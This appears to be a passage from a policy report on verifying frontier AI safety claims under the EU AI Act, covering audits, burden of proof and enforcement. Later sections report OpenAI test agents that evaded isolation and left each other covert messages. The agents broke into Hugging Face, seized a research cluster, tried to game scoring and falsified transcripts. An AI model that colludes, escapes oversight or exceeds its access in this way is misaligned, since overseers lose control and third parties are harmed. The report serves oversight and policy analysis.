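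The experiment covered 473 plants. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Another agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

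Duflo and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to other sectors. They also introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

Much the same conflict of interest exists in AI. Tarn can choose its evaluator, and an evaluator that wants to test Tarn's next model has a reason to soften its criticism, even if a charity funds its work.

Gujarat's remedy would be harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later, but two red teams may get different results from the same filter because one is more skilled. Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors, and only a handful may be able to test safeguards against biological weapons. Repeat checks would still work for simpler facts, such as the filter's threshold or whether graders scored the answers correctly. If ten providers each had four external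 evaluations a year, one for each of four risks, the AI Office could match Gujarat's 20% recheck rate by rechecking eight of the 40.

Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay auditors, including through insurers, a regulator-run fund, and an industry levy. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best.

They also propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, with certification giving developers some protection in lawsuits. Gujarat's auditors were also licensed, so licensing alone may not achieve much. Legal protection would give companies even more reason to look for a lenient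 certifier, unless someone else chooses the certifier for them.

### How much assurance an audit gives

"Independently audited" can describe three weeks of testing or years of continuous access. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their January 2026 estimates of cost and readiness are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
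|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, filters on and off, some internal documents | Obvious failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2 | Months; some access to the model's internals, logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample | $1 million or more; possible by mid-2026 |
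| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

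They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 audit of Anthropic's public service would almost certainly have missed the eleven months in which filters were off on its contractor platforms. An AAL-2 audit could have found the gap if the auditors had sampled those platforms.

Ten AAL-2 audits would cost at least $10 million, about as much as the Commission's entire €9.08 million tender for technical help. The largest AI companies could easily pay this, which is one reason it matters who chooses the auditor.

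### Reviews that companies have allowed

The best-documented reviews are METR's assessments of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. The first was a 2025 trial covering *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful action on their own was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions, so it could also judge whether the redactions were justified. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in some places.

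A review from May 2026 was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

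METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic's report did not establish it, which is the more useful finding for an official. METR published its original review alongside its review of a revised draft, so readers can see what it thought before Anthropic made corrections. The AI Office should ask for both versions of any review, since a company can otherwise fix the faults and present only the favourable final opinion.

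METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning, and saw confidential evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published, but they couldn't edit its conclusions. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, it had left out nothing important to those conclusions. A regulator could require such a statement in every external report.

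METR has also tested the systems companies use to monitor their own agents. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system, and in October 2026 METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises revealed several new weaknesses.

Some assessments rely more on the company's word. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. Relying on such answers is reasonable for a voluntary evaluation, but a private evaluator can't fine a company for a wrong answer, as the Commission can after a formal request.

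### Objections to relying on outsiders

**Too few people are qualified to do this work.** Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on safety evaluations at the end of 2025. If every provider suddenly needed a thorough audit, some auditors would skip steps. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers and letting specialists work under a lead auditor. Money is becoming less of a constraint, at least for METR, which secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. The AI Office could also save scarce experts for testing models and use accountants to check records.

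**Leaks.** An auditor who knows how Tarn protects its weights is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues recommend recording which files each reviewer opens, dividing access among several people, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room.

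Employees may tell a reviewer less than they know because they fear retaliation or stand to profit from a launch that a bad result could delay. Private interviews and anonymous surveys can help. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance, but these could make the problem worse if staff lose money whenever a reviewer finds a fault.

The most serious objection is false assurance, because a reassuring report can lead officials to stop checking. METR's reviews of October 2025 and March 2026 both appeared while Anthropic's filters were off on the contractor platforms. METR was not at fault, since its reviews covered the risk of models acting against people's wishes, not protection against biological weapons. But anyone who took them as general approval of Anthropic's safeguards would have been wrong. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's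 August report, on misalignment and on automated research. Neither section is about those filters.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, its assurance level and the conditions under which it stops being valid. For Tarn, a report might cover one version of the filter on two named access routes and expire as soon as Tarn changes the threshold. The AI Office would then know when it needed a new report.

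## Deciding and acting on incomplete evidence

Suppose the AI Office has reviewed Tarn's documents, tested its filter, checked the running service and read an outside audit. Tarn reports that its improved filter lets 0.5% of groups through, which means an expected 0.005 attacks a year. Officials think the share could be as high as 5%, which would mean 0.05. Tarn's own limit of 0.01 attacks a year lies between these figures. A study to settle the question would need hundreds of groups working for weeks, so the AI Office has to decide without one.

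### Who has to prove what

The outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, because this evidence is not enough for Tarn to prove that the risk is acceptable or for the Commission to prove that it is unacceptable.

Before release, Tarn must justify its decision to proceed, because the Code requires this of signatories. This is sensible because Tarn has the data, can run tests most cheaply and profits from the release. But nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, so an authority that demanded this would block every model. The authority can fairly ask Tarn to test each scenario it has named and to explain each number.

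The European Commission has to make the case if it wants to fine Tarn or change its product. Its implementing regulation mentions using information "necessary to prove an infringement". Officials can make their task easier by choosing what to prove, since it is much simpler to show from Tarn's own documents that the company never tested its account monitoring than to show that its model is too dangerous.

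### Combining weak evidence

Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence if they miss different things. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that Tarn's filter has a serious weakness. Tarn's red team, an outside evaluator and the AI Office each run a test that would find such a weakness half the time, and none finds one. If the tests are independent, all three would miss a weakness only 12.5% of the time, so the official's estimate falls from 50% to 11%.

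Now suppose that all three teams tested only in English, and that 30% of serious weaknesses appear only in other languages. Each test still finds half of all serious weaknesses, but the chance that all three miss a given one rises to about 32%. The official's estimate then falls only to 24%, and more English tests could not bring it below 23%. Adding one test in other languages that finds half of the weaknesses that appear only in those languages would lower it to 14%.

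Safeguards combine in the same way. If Tarn's filter misses 5% of attacks and its reviewers miss 20% of those, only 1% get past both. But the reviewers mostly see cases the filter scored highly, so an attack that gets past the filter may never reach them, and the real figure could be close to 5%. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on a break-in described below, concludes that security controls must be "independent of one another". To check this, an official can ask which single fault would defeat several safeguards or distort several tests at once.

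### When a safety margin is enough

If officials know roughly how wrong an estimate could be, they can add a safety margin instead of finding the exact number. Tarn assumes 1,000 serious attempts a year. If the true number is almost certainly between 100 and 10,000, a tenfold margin covers the error.

A margin is much less useful against a new kind of failure. If someone publishes a method that gets every group past the filter, the share of groups that succeed rises from 0.5% to 100%, a 200-fold increase. A margin large enough to cover that increase would rule out almost any release.

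Tarn can instead limit how long such a failure lasts. Suppose one such method appears each year and attempts are spread evenly through the year. If Tarn takes two days to close the gap, the failure adds about 0.005 expected attacks. If Tarn takes 30 days, it adds about 0.08, which is eight times Tarn's annual limit. For this kind of risk, an official should care more about how fast Tarn can make repairs than about its margin.

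### Two ways to be wrong

The AI Office can err by leaving an unsafe model on the market or by restricting a safe one. Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe, *L* the loss from leaving an unsafe model on the market, and *B* the loss from restricting a safe one. Restricting the model has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose leaving an unsafe model available for three months would cost an expected €1 billion, and withdrawing a safe one for that time would cost €50 million. Withdrawal is then justified if the chance that the model is unsafe is more than about 5%. If a narrower restriction removed the same danger for €2 million, a 0.2% chance would be enough. Officials should therefore look for the narrowest measure that works before they argue about probabilities.

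Taken too far, this reasoning would justify blocking anything, because a large enough imagined disaster outweighs any loss from blocking. An authority therefore needs evidence for *p* as well as a large *L*. It should also count the losses from blocking that are hard to see, such as biologists being unable to finish their research or users moving to a less protected model.

The case for acting on thin evidence also depends on whether the authority can correct a mistake. The Commission can lift an unnecessary restriction next month, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The case is therefore stronger when Tarn is about to publish its weights than when it is keeping the model on its own servers.

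### The possible responses

Holistic AI's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* reproduces the main legal text. Together with the implementing regulation and the Act's article on fines, it gives the Commission these options:

| Response | What the Commission needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | An open question about compliance or risk | The provider may offer only vague assurances |
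| Binding commitments | An offer from the provider to reduce a systemic risk | The provider proposes the terms |
| Required mitigations | An evaluation under Article 92 that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level | Evaluations take time and scarce staff |
| Interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage, and a prima facie (first-sight) finding of an infringement | Fuller evidence may show that the Commission was wrong |
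| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Grounds for considering the step necessary and appropriate | Legitimate users lose the model, and downloaded copies remain |
| Fine | A finding that the provider broke the rules or failed to cooperate | A fine alone doesn't make the model safer |

The Commission doesn't have to go through these in order. It can impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. But it can't require new mitigations for a systemic risk on the basis of documents alone, because Article 93 requires an evaluation first.

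Christoph compares binding commitments to a procedure in EU competition law, in which a company changes its conduct and the Commission makes no finding that it broke the law. This helps when nobody can measure a safeguard well, because the company and the regulator can agree on what to fix without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. If Tarn's turnover is €200 million, it could have to pay 7.5% of it. As Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes, the Commission can also fine a provider for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for those failures, but that figure seems to come from a different article of the Act.)

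Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus annexes with evidence. The provider can also see the Commission's file. It can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings. It can reopen them if the provider breaks its commitments, the provider's information was misleading, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the conduct ended if it was continuous. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years.

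### A decision on Tarn's filter

The AI Office might record four findings:

1. The filter worked on all 59 accounts that officials tested on each of Tarn's four access routes. They accept that it was running, at least on those dates.
2. The safeguards clearly help, but with an upper limit of 10.2%, Tarn narrowly failed to support its claim that testers solve fewer than 10% of tasks.
3. Tarn never tested whether its reviewers would connect questions spread over several weeks, or whether the filter works in customers' products. Its justification leaves out two of its own scenarios.
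4. Tarn has not shown that it meets its limit of 0.01 attacks a year, even without a safety margin.

Withdrawing the model would be excessive, because the safeguards work fairly well and most users never ask about dangerous biology. Closing the file would be wrong too, given the third and fourth findings. In a structured dialogue, Tarn could offer to:

- use its strict filter threshold in customers' products until it has tested them
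- test its account monitoring within 60 days, with planted accounts that spread their questions over several weeks
- pay for a new test of the filter with 400 tasks, run by testers whom the AI Office chooses
- close any general method of getting past the filter within two days, or stop answering advanced biology questions until it has done so

The Commission would then make these commitments binding. The strict threshold would block many more harmless conversations, so the commitment to use it ends when Tarn completes the test. The other three commitments are much less burdensome than a withdrawal.

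If Tarn refuses, the Commission has already done the evaluation it needs to require mitigations. It should base the requirement on the untested scenarios, because Tarn could reasonably dispute that missing a target by 0.2 percentage points raises "serious" concern. The decision should also state what would change it. For example, if reviewers miss nearly all the planted accounts, the Commission would limit advanced biology answers to verified researchers.

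### The break-in at Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026. The agents had to exploit flaws in software to find hidden answers, and each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet through a shared internal service for software packages.

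| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the shared service. Security staff begin repairs, which also erase the messages, and the tests later resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
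| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed login credentials and break into Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own research systems and gain full control of one cluster |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It connects them to the break-in and discloses its involvement |

The managers who handled the July outage did not know how significant the earlier messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs.

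The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many already had the right answer but expected the scoring program to reject it because they had found it by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

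OpenAI had safeguards that could have helped, but they were not running on this test. The company says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This claim may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with what it learned from the incident. In a later experiment, the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

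### What the outside investigation found

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined quickly. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this, because the agents were responding to each other.

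The three investigators worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days and read records from about 1,300 agents. The seven questions OpenAI agreed to did not cover how well its safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. The investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they noted it.

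The evidence had two weaknesses. First, agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Second, there was so much data that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

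### What an incident proves

An incident can establish facts that a planned test would miss. This one proved that OpenAI's agents could cooperate against their instructions, and that important safeguards were not running where they were needed. It doesn't show how often released models would cooperate in this way, because these agents had impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and, in some cases, enough computing power to keep trying for days.

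Counting incidents is an even less reliable way to compare companies, because the count depends on how hard each company looks and how much it discloses. Anthropic, for example, found its three break-ins only when it reviewed old tests. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said in September that a Gemini model had guessed login details and entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had treated the systems as part of the test. Soares also writes that OpenAI did not send the EU a required report about an incident in May in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

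An official should therefore ask every provider to run the same search and report which tests it reviewed, how it looked for escapes, and how many it found per thousand runs. Early warnings deserve as much attention as the final damage. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access about six weeks before the break-in, and stopping the tests then would have led to far less damage.

### Investigations in Brussels and California

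The Commission was soon in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about agents taking over a European website. AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes a spokesman referring to "many losses of control recently". The EU's scientific panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

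The Commission sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and its next step may be formal proceedings. These could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December, the Commission said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

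California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance by interfering with rights the public shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

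A court can check that allegation by comparing records with public statements, which is much easier than deciding how safe OpenAI's models are. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 per violation of its competition law. Unless the court counts very many violations, an order to change practices would matter more than the penalties. Other states are also pressing the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15.

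### Whether the Act covers testing before release

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model". Article 55 supports this reading because it mentions risks from development. The reading also fits the law's purpose, since a model can harm outsiders before its release.

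Opponents rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" built around concepts like placing a product on the market. On a strict reading, a model that a company never sells might not come under the Act.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the testing moved into real-world conditions when the agents reached Hugging Face, but OpenAI could answer that it had planned a closed test and lost control of it. The Commission may have a stronger case on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market when the tests began, the exemption, which covers work before release, would be hard to apply to it.

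The duties probably should cover such tests, but the wording leaves enough doubt that a court may have to decide. Even if the Commission wins, its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model would do nothing about one that was never on the market. Requiring mitigations and imposing fines would be more useful.

### What each side wants

OpenAI's spokesman objects that California has singled the company out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and points to the reports OpenAI published and the safeguards it has since strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a fair argument against treating OpenAI as uniquely careless, and punishing the company that discloses most could lead others to disclose less. But other companies having the same problem doesn't excuse OpenAI for missing the warnings in May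 or for running the test without its monitors.

Many safety researchers consider present safeguards far too weak. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Soares that they are "entirely inadequate". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which METR admits could take weeks or months.

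The best argument against sweeping restrictions is OpenAI's finding that its ordinary safeguards cut the dangerous behaviour more than 100-fold. If that finding holds, regulators could get most of the benefit of such restrictions by requiring those safeguards in internal tests too. But it comes from OpenAI's own experiment on one kind of task, so outsiders should repeat the experiment before a regulator relies on it.

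The Commission says it has "everything in place" to enforce safety. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, agrees that the powers exist but wants more money, expertise and political support for the AI Office. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and now uses a different one. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which mitigations they could require, such as cutting models off from the internet until a company has solved its safety problems. The Commission could write such a condition into binding commitments with OpenAI and Anthropic, and apply it to all their tests of models with strong cyber abilities, including future models.
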